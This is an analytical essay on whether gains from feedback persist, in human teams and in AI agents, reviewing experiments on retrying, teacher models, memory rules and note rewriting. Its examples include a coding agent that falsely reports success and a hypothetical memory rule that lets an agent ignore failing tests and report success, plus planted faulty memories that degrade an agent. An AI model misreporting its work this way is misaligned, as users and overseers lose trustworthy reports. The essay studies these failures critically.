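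A team can lose an improvement when members leave, even if nobody has forgotten it. If the intelligence officer has learned to send reports on at once, he takes that habit with him to his next post. If a company commander has learned to phone him and ask, the arrangement ends when either of them leaves. A written rule that every company must acknowledge every report can survive both departures if the newcomers read it and someone enforces it. A staff could therefore lose most of its gain within a year even if every officer who heard the critique still remembered it, which suggests that researchers should test the original members and the current team separately.

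*Helping Teams to Help Themselves* provides some evidence on what people might take with them to a new team. In the study, 174 business students in 35 teams worked through four cases over ten weeks. All the teams debriefed themselves, but some used a guide that made them return to the lessons of their earlier debriefs. The guided teams worked together better, and teams that worked together better also tended to perform better and have members who were more ready for teamwork in general. The study did not test whether this readiness led to better performance in a new team. The researchers randomised nine class sections rather than individual teams, so differences between the sections could account for part of the result.

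A guide like this might also reduce the need for an outside critic, since the team keeps its own record of what to fix. But these teams held debriefs throughout the ten weeks, and the study had no comparison teams that practised without them.

### When the feedback never stops

The longest records come from workplaces where feedback is a permanent routine. Robert Pritchard and colleagues developed the Productivity Measurement and Enhancement System, or ProMES, and first tried it in the U.S. Air Force. It combines a unit's performance measures into one score and shows the unit each month where an improvement would help most.

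Supervisors and workers first list what their unit should produce and choose a measure for each product. They then agree how good or bad each level of that measure is. In a workshop that repaired communication and navigation equipment, for example, they set 60 items waiting for maintenance as neutral, worth 0 points. Ten items waiting was worth +95 and 110 was worth −100. Points don't have to change evenly between these levels, so clearing ten items may be worth a lot at one backlog size and little at another. Each month the unit receives its scores and a list of its measures, ranked by how many points one step of improvement on each would bring.

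Most ProMES feedback is about outcomes, such as delivery time for a part or the number of paperwork errors. The ranked list adds advice on where to direct effort, but nobody tells the unit who failed to inform whom. ProMES is therefore evidence more about repeated feedback in general than about critique of how a team works.

In the Air Force trial, the researchers measured five units for eight months before giving any feedback. Monthly feedback reports began in the ninth month, formal goals in the fourteenth and time off as a reward in the nineteenth. Each addition stayed in place until the study ended after 23 months. In Pritchard and colleagues' original analysis, the units achieved 50% of their maximum possible gain during the feedback period, 75% once they also had goals, and 76% once the reward was added.

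The improvement lasted 15 months, much longer than any debriefing experiment has followed its teams. But the units received reports every month. They may have adopted better habits that would have lasted without the reports, or everyone may have stayed attentive because they expected another one. The trial would have needed a period without reports to distinguish between these explanations.

### Did the weakest units really gain most?

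*Development and Test of a Theory of Work Team Productivity* (Sawyer, Pritchard and colleagues, 2001) reanalysed the 23 months of data and concluded that feedback helped the weakest units most. The table shows how far each unit was from its best possible score, averaged over its measures.

| Unit | Average shortfall before feedback | Shortfall in month 13 | Share of shortfall closed |
|---|---|---|---|
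| Receiving | 95.6 | 10.4 | 89% |
| Storage and issue | 82.6 | 20.5 | 75% |
| Pickup and delivery | 80.9 | 45.6 | 44% |
| Inspection | 52.9 | 12.8 | 76% |
| Communication and navigation | 48.4 | 38.7 | 20% |

Regression to the mean could produce some of this pattern. Sawyer and colleagues tried to remove it by adding each measure's previous-month shortfall to their model. The long baseline also helps, because one unlucky month can't give a unit an average shortfall of 95 points over eight months. I worry more about the other end of the comparison, because it is a single month.

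The pattern is also less consistent than the conclusion suggests. Inspection was one of the stronger units, yet it closed as large a share of its shortfall as storage and issue did. It also gained more points than pickup and delivery, one of the three weakest units. Weak units had more points to gain, which alone makes their gains look larger.

A more serious difficulty is that all five units began receiving reports in the same month. Four of them, including the three weakest, belonged to the same branch on the same base. A new supervisor or a lighter workload in that branch would have looked like an effect of the reports. Practice is less likely to explain the improvement here than in a student experiment, because these people had been doing the work daily for at least eight months before the reports began.

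Sawyer and colleagues also estimate that goal setting raised each measure by about 5 points a month, which they add up to 51 points over ten months. Their own model implies a smaller total. In it, every point already gained reduces the next month's expected rise by 0.37 points, so a constant monthly push levels off at

5.08 ÷ 0.37 ≈ 14 points

Their alternative estimates give about 20. On either set of figures, a permanent routine raises a unit to a higher level and holds it there, rather than adding the same gain every month.

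Hospitals have similar routines. Rapin, Gendron and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback on clinical team performance*, studied a Swiss hospital where more than 50 units receive regular reports on 12 measures, such as pressure ulcers and staff absence. In the three units they examined, the reports led to local projects and sometimes to better figures, but not necessarily to changes in clinical practice or patient outcomes. They cite a review of 140 randomised studies in which feedback improved compliance with recommended practice by a median of 4.3%, with the middle half of results between 0.5% and 16%. They followed no unit after its reports stopped, so their study offers little evidence of what a hospital would lose by ending them.

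### Twenty software testers and a new task

A small recent study, *More than a Judge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), did withdraw the feedback and change the task, though it studied individuals rather than teams. Twenty testers looked for faults in three applications and wrote reports on them. An AI system scored how well they wrote and how many of the required functions they covered, and told them what to rewrite and which functions they had missed.

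The researchers divided the testers into two groups with similar past performance. Both groups first tested a management system. One group then received feedback and revised its reports before testing a shopping site. The other group went straight to the shopping site without feedback. On their first reports about the shopping site, the testers who had received feedback averaged higher for writing (87.5 versus 79.0) but lower for coverage (90.0 versus 93.4).

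The two groups had almost equal starting scores for writing, so we can calculate the gain specific to feedback from the individual results. The group with feedback rose by 4.7 points from the first application to the second, and the other group fell by 4.0, a difference of 8.7. The difference is borderline statistically significant (t ≈ 2.1), and two testers account for much of it. One with feedback rose by 31 points after a very poor start, and one without it fell by 23. Without these two testers, the difference is 3.6 points. Most testers in each group wrote slightly worse reports on the shopping site than on the first application.

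Wang and colleagues attribute the lower coverage to one tester who missed nearly half the functions. Without him, the group with feedback is slightly ahead, at 94.1. But they make no similar adjustment to the writing scores, where removing the weakest tester from the other group would cut the feedback group's lead from 8.5 points to 4.3.

Writing habits may carry over more easily than coverage. A tester who has learned to number his steps and state the expected result can do so for any application, but a list of functions he missed in a management system is little help in deciding what to check on a shopping site. Wang and colleagues also point out that most people know how shopping sites work, which left little room for feedback to improve coverage.

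By the third application, both groups had received feedback once. Average scores were 5 points higher for writing and 7 points higher for coverage than on the first application, but practice could explain both gains because there was no longer an untreated group to compare against. The group that received feedback on the first application averaged 86.2 for writing, while the group that received it more recently averaged 89.6. This gap could be due to the improvement fading over time or to chance.

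The same AI system gave the advice and scored the results, so the testers may partly have learned what it scores highly. The group with feedback also had an extra round of practice, because it revised its first reports before moving on. Of the 17 testers who answered a questionnaire, 16 had used other AI tools during the tasks.

Despite its faults, this study had a practice-only comparison, a task without feedback and a new application. None of the team studies discussed so far combined a practice-only group, withdrawal of feedback and a new task. Jarrett never withdrew the reviews or changed the map, and Carroll and colleagues could not compare kinds of feedback in their live exercises. A team experiment with all three may exist elsewhere, but these studies don't show whether critiqued teams keep their advantage after feedback stops.

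## Do AI agents improve because of feedback, or because they try again?

AI agents improve for both reasons, and the two contribute about equally when the feedback is good. In an experiment with thirteen language models, simply trying again produced about half of the improvement that the models made with their best teacher, and about two thirds or more of the improvement they made with an average teacher.

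### Why a second attempt helps

A battle staff gets better with practice because its officers learn. A language model's weights stay the same from one attempt to the next, but its score can still rise, because it picks its words partly at random. A second attempt is a second draw, with more computation behind it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem each time it tries, whatever happened before. Its chance of solving the problem at least once in k attempts is

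1 − (1 − 0.1)^k

which comes to 65% for ten attempts. Someone who wrote the model a comment after each failure could easily believe that the comments had raised its success rate from 10% to 65%.

To measure how much outside feedback helps an agent, researchers need a retry baseline, which is the score the agent reaches with the same number of attempts but without that feedback. This baseline serves the same purpose as the practice-only group in a team experiment. Subtracting it from the agent's score with feedback gives the feedback-specific gain.

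The question goes back to 2023, when papers on two methods reported improvements. In Reflexion, agents keep notes on their failures, and in Self-Refine, models criticise and revise their own output. Other researchers found that models without an outside signal corrected their own reasoning poorly and sometimes made it worse. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, traces the disagreement partly to experiments that changed several things at once.

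The 65% also depends on something outside the model recognising the right answer if it is among the ten. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) tested revision without such help. Five models and a group of paid annotators answered questions, then saw their answers again and could keep or change them. On multiple-choice mathematics, the models' accuracy barely moved (by −1.8% to +0.6% of the starting score), while the annotators' average rose from 83% to 88%. When they guessed the rating that went with a film review, every model's error grew, by 5% to 29%, while the annotators' average error fell by 18%.

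The people may have improved because they had rushed their first attempt. The models had no new information, and Tao and colleagues found that their revised mathematics answers were generally no better than fresh ones. The five models are old, but two models from the GPT-5 series showed the same pattern.

### Thirteen models as students and teachers

Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, did use a checker, and measured how much feedback helps beyond retrying alone. They tested thirteen open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from about 1 billion to 120 billion parameters. A student model attempted a problem and a program checked the answer. If the answer was wrong, a teacher model, instructed not to reveal the final answer, read the attempt and explained the most important mistake. The student then tried again, up to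 ten attempts in all. Every model took both roles, which made 169 student-teacher pairs for each set of problems.

In the retry condition, the student received its previous attempt and an instruction to produce a corrected solution, with no comment on what was wrong. In the self-feedback condition, the same model acted as both student and teacher. The table shows how many percentage points the share of solved problems rose between the first and tenth attempts. The "average teacher" column covers all the pairs.

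| Problems | Retry alone | Self-feedback | Average teacher | Best teacher | Retry as a share of the best-teacher gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 20.7 | 24.7 | 28.3 | 36.9 | 56% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 17.8 | 23.8 | 27.2 | 35.1 | 51% |
| BBEH Linguini (puzzles about unfamiliar languages) | 7.6 | 9.1 | 10.7 | 17.6 | 43% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 17.8 | 23.1 | 50% |

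Among Jarrett's tank crews, practice also accounted for a little over half of the reviewed teams' gain. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the crews were learning, while the models were mostly sampling new attempts.

Self-feedback added an average of only 1.5 to 6 points over retrying, but results varied widely between models. On Omni-MATH, Qwen3.5-9B gained 53 points with self-feedback and 25 by retrying, while GPT-OSS-120B gained 7 with self-feedback and 14 by retrying. Seven of the thirteen models did better on that set with self-feedback than by retrying, and six did worse.

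The first five of ten attempts brought 71% to 87% of the total gain. The second attempt, the first to follow any feedback, brought 31% to 58% on its own. This supports giving a few good comments and then stopping, at least on problems that a model can attempt in one go.

The student mattered much more than the teacher. The choice of student model accounted for 80% to 96% of the variation in gains between pairs, and the choice of teacher accounted for 1% to 13%. But this comparison favours the student for two reasons. Retrying helps whoever the teacher is, and that part of the gain is counted as the student's effect. The students also included very small models that could hardly do the tasks, such as Llama-1B, which never solved even 1% of the grid puzzles. For a given student, final scores with the best and worst teachers still differed by 9 to 16 points on average.

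In roughly 30% to 41% of comparable pairs of teachers, students did better with the teacher that had solved fewer problems itself on the first attempt.

### How much of the teacher's advantage is real?

Cupiał and colleagues picked the teacher that led to each student's highest final score as its best teacher, so some of those teachers will have been lucky. Each score comes from 300 to 512 problems and has a standard error of about 2 points. If all thirteen teachers had been equally good, picking the highest score would have added about 1.7 standard errors, or roughly 4 points. The best teachers' advantage over retrying was 10 to 17 points, so luck can't explain most of it. One model, Gemma4-26B, was also the best teacher for 10 of the 13 students on Omni-MATH, whereas luck would have spread the wins more widely.

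Someone who can't try out thirteen critics first should look at the average teacher, whose advantage over retrying was 3 to 9 points.

One retry run looks faulty. The first attempt comes before any feedback, so a model should start at about the same score in every condition. On the grid puzzles, Gemma4-31B started at about 10% in the retry condition and 53% in the others. Leaving it out shrinks the best teachers' lead over retrying in final score on those puzzles from 15 points to about 12, but retrying still produces half the gain that the best teachers do.

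On the programming problems and the grid puzzles, the teachers also saw diagnostics from the checker, such as which test had failed, and could pass these on. Students who retried alone didn't get this information. This can't fully explain the advantage of having a teacher, because students with the best teachers also did much better than those who retried alone on the other two sets, where the teachers saw only the problem and the attempt.

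The gains may overstate how much the models' problem-solving improved. Qwen3.5-27B solved about 13% of the Omni-MATH problems on its first attempt, fewer than the much smaller Gemma4-E2B, and then reached 62% by retrying alone. Many of its first answers may have been incomplete or in the wrong format.

The checker affects the results in every column. Each conversation ended as soon as the student gave a correct answer, so students could not spoil a correct answer by revising it, and they could infer from a request to try again that their last attempt had failed. This is why retrying worked so well here and did nothing for the models that Tao and colleagues studied. It also means that "retry alone" included a little outcome feedback. Anyone supervising an agent on a task with no automatic test should expect less from only asking it to try again.

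The baseline might have been higher if the students had retried without seeing their own failed solutions. İşcan found that seeing them can hurt. He tested three very small coding models, of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 290 cases in which a model had already failed a programming problem eight times. Each model got four more attempts per condition. The models solved 8 cases when they saw their failed code and 26 when they started afresh without it. Adding facts from running the failed code, such as what a test had expected, also raised the total from 8 to 26, while adding generic bullet points in the same format raised it only to 11. The facts therefore helped, but only enough to offset the harm of showing the failed code. Larger models may not have this problem, but an experiment that compares feedback only with revising a failed attempt could overstate what feedback adds.

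The teachers' comments also differed from the process feedback in the team studies because they addressed the content of the task. In one grid puzzle, the student assumed that two parts of a pattern were mirror images. The teacher replied that they were rotations and gave the angle for each part. The student then solved the puzzle, which was easy once it had the rule. An Army observer who gave this kind of help would be telling the staff where to put its tanks. The experiment is good evidence that expert help with the content of a task beats retrying, but it provides little evidence about comments on how an agent works. The teachers were also models, so the experiment doesn't show how well human teachers would have done.

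### When more rounds make the work worse

In *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025), conversations continued after the first correct answer, and quality often fell. Models writing code tended to settle on an approach at once, and later requests for improvement mostly made the code longer and more elaborate. When prompted for better performance, Claude wrote correct code 90% of the time on the first turn. The stronger models' success rates then fell quickly, often to near zero by the fourth turn.

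Longer research tasks seem to show the same decline. In *RSIBench-Data*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents prepare training data for another model on each of six benchmarks, then revise the data after seeing the model's test results. A later attempt beat the first in 14 of the 24 runs. In 23 runs the agent kept going after its best attempt, and its final attempt scored lower in 18 of these and the same in 5.

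These counts are weaker evidence than they seem. Every run must end at or below its own peak. A typical run had four or five attempts, so if scores had varied at random with no trend, a later attempt would have beaten the first in roughly 18 of the 24 runs. The counts therefore don't show whether feedback made the data better or worse. Meng and colleagues also ran each combination only once.

Individual runs are more informative. On a mathematics benchmark, one agent stayed below 15% for eight attempts and then jumped to 55%, too large a rise to be luck. In a separate trial, a model scored 33% before an agent began training it, 8% after the agent's first attempt, and 21% after its revisions. A chart of the attempts would show steady progress for much of the run, but the agent was mainly undoing damage from its first attempt.

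The feedback in these runs consisted of scores, records of the model's attempts and automatic test results. No critic told the agent what was wrong with its approach, so the runs are evidence about repeated revision in general.

An agent's work sometimes stops improving despite further feedback. In *Write, Execute, Refine* (2026), a model rewrote an agent's instructions after seeing how they had worked. Two revisions raised the agent's success rate from 67.3% to 76.6%, and a third lowered it to 75.3%. These percentages are consistent with a test of about 150 tasks, in which case the drop would be two tasks.

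### Models that resist correct feedback

Accurate feedback helps only if the agent acts on it. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to make the feedback nearly perfect. A model that could see the correct answer, and the full solution where one existed, explained each mistake without giving the answer away. The models receiving this feedback had up to ten rounds to correct their answers. They improved quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On the AIME, a hard mathematics competition, even the best of them stayed 15 to 25 points below the score that Jiang and colleagues calculated for a model that used all the feedback.

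Another model then classified the errors that two versions of Claude 3.7 never corrected. Depending on the test, it attributed between 63% and 100% of them to the student model's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of a sample of its classifications.

Detailed feedback still worked much better than just saying the answer was wrong. With detailed feedback, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on the AIME, 26.7 points higher than without the details. The competition has 30 problems, so the difference is only eight problems.

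On multiple-choice questions, the student models often kept returning to the same one or two wrong answers. A person who is told that A is wrong will pick another letter, and with four options can't fail more than three times. Jiang and colleagues tried generating 25 answers each round and discarding any that the student had already given, which raised scores but didn't close the gap. Repetition therefore explained part of the resistance to feedback. Neither the students' confidence in their first answers nor their familiarity with the subject explained the rest.

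Small models that use tools can repeat themselves even more directly. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested whether an agent is less likely to repeat a tool call after seeing it fail. It found that this did not happen for any combination of model and error type. Showing the agent the failure of a slightly different call had most of the same effect, which suggests that the models were largely copying text they had been shown.

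This also happens with real users. In one of the coding sessions collected in *SWE-chat* (2026), the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting while the user kept correcting it. The student models in *Feedback Friction* are well behind current models, and one session can't show how common the problem is, but it does show why a critic should check whether the next version contains the correction instead of assuming that a clear comment was enough.

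### When the critic is a person

Studies with human critics are fewer, and most leave out part of the comparison. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked two models to revise answers that real users had complained about. The models revised each answer once, either with the complaint or without it. With the complaint, the larger model fixed 89% of the problems, compared with 70% without it. The smaller model fixed 53% with the complaint and 26% without it. The feedback therefore added 19 percentage points for the larger model and 27 for the smaller one.

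However, an AI judge scored each revision on whether it dealt with the complaint, which only one of the two versions had seen. The judge agreed only weakly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It was much more reliable (0.81) on answers in which the researchers had planted errors. On those answers, feedback that spelled out the problem to varying degrees raised the larger model's success from 86% to 96% and the smaller one's from 43% to 78%. The larger model found most of the planted errors just from being asked to improve the answer, so feedback helped it less.

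A judge comparing the larger model's two revisions overall more often chose the one made without feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute this to the judge, which often missed real corrections. If they are right, an organisation that relies on AI judges could wrongly conclude that its users' comments are worthless.

In *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), people were better than models at guiding many rounds of work. The task was to get GPT-5 to write code that reproduced a picture of an animal. In each of 15 rounds, an instructor compared the picture with the latest drawing and told GPT-5 what to change. Human and AI instructors did about equally well at first. Independent human raters judged that the drawings became 23% more similar to the picture under human instructors and got worse when GPT-5 was the instructor. By the last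 round, the human-led drawings were better, with an effect size of d = 1.49.

Both groups had the same number of attempts, so extra tries alone can't explain the difference. The human instructors wrote about 18 words at a time, mostly saying what to change, while GPT-5 wrote about 755, mostly describing the picture. Limiting GPT-5 to 10, 20 or 30 words didn't help. One person working through all the rounds did as well as a chain of different people, so the advantage didn't come from pooling ideas.

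People also protected the work from bad revisions. Before each instruction, the instructor could go back to the previous drawing if the new one was worse. Without that step, the human-led drawings ended up significantly worse. When a person wrote the instructions, an AI chose between the two drawings just as well as a person did, but when an AI wrote them, the drawings were much better if a person chose.

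Hu and colleagues didn't test GPT-5 trying again without human guidance, so we can't tell from their study how much the guidance adds beyond retrying. The instructions also told GPT-5 what the picture looked like, so they were partly a description of the task.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) came closest to the right comparison in *Aligning Autoresearch*. They had an AI agent build a test for other AI agents and revise it over ten rounds to make it hard but fair. After five rounds, they split one run into two branches. In one branch, a researcher looked at the results and wrote what the agent should do next, while in the other the agent carried on alone. The two branches were identical up to the split, which no experiment with human teams can arrange. The branch with human guidance produced the harder test.

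The same study suggests that more detailed guidance helps more. In another experiment, a one-sentence human instruction at the start lowered a solver's score on the finished test from 90 to 84, where lower is better, while a detailed specification with a hand-picked list of sources lowered it to 44. But each test had only ten tasks, and Li and colleagues split only one run, so chance could have decided which branch came out ahead.

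## Do corrections carry over to an AI agent's later tasks?

Corrections carry over mostly when the same task comes back or when a program checks the agent's work against the correction. In one experiment, a simulated user corrected agents on 60 coding tasks. On 49 new tasks, the corrected agents' first attempts scored less than two points higher than those of agents with no memory.

Correcting a model doesn't change its weights, so the correction affects the next task only if a person or program stores it and the agent then acts on it.

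### Four places to keep a correction

Suppose a coding agent reports that it has fixed a bug, but the user finds that the program no longer starts. The user tells the agent, "Run the tests before you report success."

At first, this correction exists only in the current conversation and is gone when the user opens a new one. It can also disappear during a long task, because a model can take in only so much text and many agents replace older text with a summary. *AMBER* (2026) measured this loss in agents that rewrote their memory at every step. An error message about an invalid action was still in memory two steps later in 25.6% of runs, and five steps later in 0.8%. These agents repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for agents that only added to their memory. While the correction lasts, the agent can also apply it where it isn't needed. If the user next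 asks for a spelling fix in the manual, the agent may run every test first.

A memory system can save the correction as a note for later tasks. The note may last for years, but the agent may not find it or may disregard it. In the hardest tasks of *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents retrieved text containing the correct, most recent value in 55 cases and acted on it in 30 of them. A note can also leave out conditions that the user took for granted. For example, the user may have meant the correction for a project whose tests take a minute, but the agent may apply it to one whose tests take six hours. Anyone with access to the memory can read, edit or delete the note if they know it exists.

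A developer can make a correction carry over to later tasks by adding it to the agent's standing instructions or by changing the program that runs the agent. For example, the program could reject a report of success unless the log shows that the agent ran tests. An instruction covers every task, including those with no tests to run, but it stops working if someone removes it or the agent overlooks it among many others. The program's check works even if the agent overlooks the rule, until someone switches the check off. Developers can read both the instructions and the program, and review changes to them as they would any other code.

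Finally, the developer can train the model on examples of agents that test before reporting. The habit is then stored in the model's weights, so the agent doesn't need a note. It may also appear in the work of everyone who uses that model, whether or not they want it. Nobody can look up the correction in the weights or delete only that correction, so the only way to check whether it is still there is to give the model tasks and watch what it does. Later training can weaken the habit, and a replacement model may never have had it.

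### Three experiments on later tasks

Three experiments stored corrections as text without changing the model's weights. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested customer service at a simulated bank. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested coding and other tasks. *SYNACT* (Liu, Li and Klinkner, 2026) tested database queries, shell commands, a crafting game and retail customer service. The differences between their designs matter more than their headline figures.

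| Experiment | Later tasks | Feedback during the later tasks | Critic | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tablan and colleagues | The same 97 tasks, three more times | Continued after every attempt | Automatic checker | One run per condition |
| Zhou and colleagues, coding | 49 new tasks from the same groups of projects | None before the first delivery, but resumed after it | Language model playing a user | Three runs |
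| Liu and colleagues | 40 to 150 new tasks of each kind | No expert, but a checker still identified failures | Claude Opus 4.6 | Three repeats |

### The same bank customers four times

In the bank experiment, agents served a customer played by another model and could search about 700 policy documents. A task counted as solved if the bank's database ended up in the right state. One group of agents had no memory. A second group learned after each attempt whether they had succeeded, and wrote themselves a lesson. A third group also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

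Mistral Large, a model that companies can run on their own machines, succeeded in 6.4% of attempts with no memory, 10.3% with the bare verdict and 17.0% with the correct actions. Compared with no memory, the verdict added 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 7.2) and the correct actions added 10.6 (5.7 to 15.7). Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7% with the correct actions, a gain of 14.9 points (8.8 to 21.1). The intervals account for the choice of tasks but not for variation between runs.

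These gains are real, but the agents had been told the answers. Mistral received the correct actions after every failure, yet it solved only 23 of the 97 tasks on its fourth attempt. The simulated customer worded things differently each time, so the agent had to recognise the situation, search its memory and apply the right rule. After solving a task with the help of correct actions, Mistral solved it again on the next attempt only 65% of the time.

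The experiment also tested whether lessons transfer between tasks. The agent attempted every task once before repeating any, so it reached the later tasks with lessons from earlier ones in memory. On these first attempts, Mistral solved 9 tasks with feedback that gave the correct actions, 5 with feedback that gave the verdict, and 6 with no memory. Sonnet solved 26 with the correct actions and 22 without memory. Lessons from one customer's problem hardly helped with another's. Tablan and colleagues, who built the memory system they were testing, suggest that each task in this benchmark depends on its own rule. That is plausible, and it means that the experiment mainly shows agents learning to handle recurring requests.

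### Sixty coding tasks, then 49 others

*TellOnce* is a system that turns a user's corrections into rules, records when each rule applies and, where possible, builds an automatic check for it. In the coding experiment, two OpenAI models worked through 60 tasks while a simulated user supplied missing information and pointed out problems. The researchers then froze the rules and gave the agents 49 other tasks. They scored the agent's first delivered version and the final version after up to 15 more turns with the user.

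| Model | First delivery, no memory | First delivery, with rules | Final delivery, no memory | Final delivery, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 36.4 | 38.2 | 57.6 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.0 | 38.6 | 62.8 | 68.2 |

The first delivery is the better test of what lasted, because the user had not yet said anything about the new task. The rules added 1.8 and 1.6 points on that delivery, while the agents without memory gained 21 and 26 points between their first and final deliveries. Some of that gain came from hearing requirements the user had not mentioned before, but the gap suggests that remembered feedback helped much less than having the user still present.

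Sol's lead of 5.4 points in the final deliveries is harder to interpret because both versions of Sol had received fresh feedback by then. The rules may have helped Sol use that feedback, or the lead may be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues show the spread across their three runs only in a chart.

The agents with rules could also make up to two internal repairs before each delivery, and the researchers did not match the amount of computation between groups, so even the small first-delivery gain may come partly from these extra attempts. The experiment also had no group of agents that worked through the 60 tasks without a user and kept their own notes, which would be the closest comparison for the effect of practice alone.

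### Preferences carry over better than solutions

Corrections had a much larger effect when they were about how the user wanted the work done. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues had three simulated users correct agents according to hidden lists of preferences, then tested the agents on new tasks without further corrections. On ClawArena, a set of office-style tasks in a changing workspace, agents without memory violated a preference in at least 98.8% of questions. With *TellOnce*, violations fell to 35% for Luna, 39% for Sol and 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On travel planning, violations fell from 38–57% to 13–15%. Task success barely changed.

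These gains are too large to be noise, since results for the three users typically varied by less than 8 points. A preference may apply to hundreds of later tasks, unlike the fix for one bug, which may never be useful again. But the checks stayed on during the test, and agents that received the relevant rules only as text still violated a preference in 50%, 56% and 85% of the ClawArena questions. The same model, GPT-6 Luna, also played the user, wrote the rules, ran the checks and scored the results, so the scoring may have repeated misreadings made in the rules and checks.

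A smaller test used the corrections one real user made over about two months of work with coding agents. The table shows how often six models followed his preferences in 19 held-out tasks.

| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No record of the preferences | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| All the rules as text | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit checks | 70.1% |

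The user complained that the agent had left debug files "again". Mem0 recorded this correction as a preference for the agent to clean up such files, which was accurate but didn't include an instruction to look for them before finishing. The version with a check inspected the final workspace. Agents often acknowledged a correction, or repeated it in their plan, and then failed to follow it. A note that the user likes tests could fail in the same way, but checking the log for a test run would catch the omission.

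### Ten rounds with an expert

Liu and colleagues looked for corrections that would help with a whole class of tasks. A small model attempted each training task eight times. The researchers picked out situations where it had made different choices and reached different outcomes, and gave these to Claude Opus 4.6, which stood in for a human expert. Claude wrote a rule of two to four lines and described the mistake it should prevent. The small model then attempted the training tasks again with the rule, and Claude revised the rule, for ten rounds in all.

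The rule for the crafting game was that the agent should check it had every ingredient before making anything, and never repeat a failing command more than twice. This advice is about how to work and names no particular item, so the agent could use it on recipes it had never seen.

The table averages the gains of four small models on new tasks, in percentage points.

| Kind of task | Test tasks | After round 1 | After round 10 | Best round |
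|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 150 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| Crafting game | 58 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 11.0 |
| Shell commands | 40 | 13.4 | 10.3 | 17.7 |
| Retail customer service | 115 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 10.9 |
| All | | 8.3 | 8.5 | 11.7 |

Repeating the feedback added almost nothing on average. The overall gain was 8.3 points after one round and stayed between about 8 and 9 points over the next nine. The paper's headline gain of 11.7 comes from picking each model's best round by its score on the test tasks, which favors rounds that scored high by chance. One possible exception is Qwen3-32B on the crafting game, where the gain rose from 11.4 points after the first round to 20.6 after the tenth. But the same agents' scores without any rule moved by 3.4 to 8.5 points from one measurement to the next, so many of the differences between rounds mean little.

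The agents also used the rule only on a second attempt at a test task. If the checker found the first result wrong, and the agent judged that its mistake matched the expert's description, it tried again with the rule. Liu and colleagues argue that a retry without the rule would have repeated the failure, because they had turned off random word sampling. The shifting scores make this doubtful, and some retries would probably have succeeded without the rule.

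Outside a benchmark, an agent often has no checker to detect that its first attempt failed, so it would have to apply the rule from the start, which is riskier. In tests on database queries, 32 to 36 attempts that had succeeded without the rule failed when it was applied from the start.

### Wrong lessons

A true lesson can still mislead an agent on later tasks. In an early version of a system described in *Hippo* (2026), an agent had to list the user's code projects with more than 100 stars. There were none, so the correct answer was "N/A". The program that wrote lessons could see this answer, and it stored the advice to return "N/A" if no project passed the threshold. The agent retrieved this lesson for three related tasks in which some projects did qualify, but it still answered "N/A" and failed each task in all eight attempts.

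A later version stored a lesson about where to find the user's projects, how to sort them by stars and how to verify the counts. The agent then solved the same three tasks in all eight attempts. The researchers had changed two things about how the program wrote lessons, so it's unclear which change mattered. The result still fits the crafting rule, since a procedure carried over to new cases where a remembered answer had done harm.

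An AI agent may relearn a bad lesson after a user deletes it. Suppose a coding agent's memory contains a rule that tests which fail once are unreliable and can be ignored. The agent ignores several failures and reports success, and its records now contain examples of this. If the user deletes only the rule, a program that later draws lessons from those records may write it again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction. The paper reports associations between older and newer lessons that are consistent with error reproduction but don't show that it happens.

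They also tested which kinds of memory are worth keeping. The agents learned from their own results, with no outside critic, and then attempted new tasks with their memories frozen. Averaged over three benchmarks and three models, agents with no memory solved 41% of the tasks, agents that stored rules and summaries solved 49%, and agents that stored the records of earlier attempts solved 53%. The best method, at 60%, kept the records, wrote new advice for a task when it seemed useful, and discarded the advice afterwards. This is a reason for someone who corrects an agent to keep the original comment and the work it referred to, as well as any rule derived from them.

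Stored records can also harm an agent's performance. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes a driving agent that imitated faulty records in its memory. Its performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs when errors were planted in its initial memory, even if it stored nothing new.

### Good lessons that repeated rewriting spoils

Many memory systems have the model rewrite its notes after every task. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, using GPT-5.4 and 19 grid puzzles it could already solve. The model still solved all 19 when it wrote its notes once, from correct solutions to all the puzzles. When it instead updated its notes after each puzzle, it could solve only about half by the tenth pass, even though those solutions were also all correct.

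In a larger test, the researchers selected 33 puzzles that the model had solved at least once in ten runs without memory. With notes it had rewritten over ten passes, the model solved only 20 of those puzzles in ten runs. Part of that drop is regression to the mean, because the researchers had selected puzzles the model had already solved without memory. But regression to the mean can't explain why average accuracy fell from 55% after the first pass to 39% after the tenth.

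Zhang and colleagues found that the model grouped dissimilar cases together and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. For example, the lesson "In this project, run the quick tests before you report success" could become "always run the tests", and after another revision "verify all work thoroughly", which gives the agent very little guidance.

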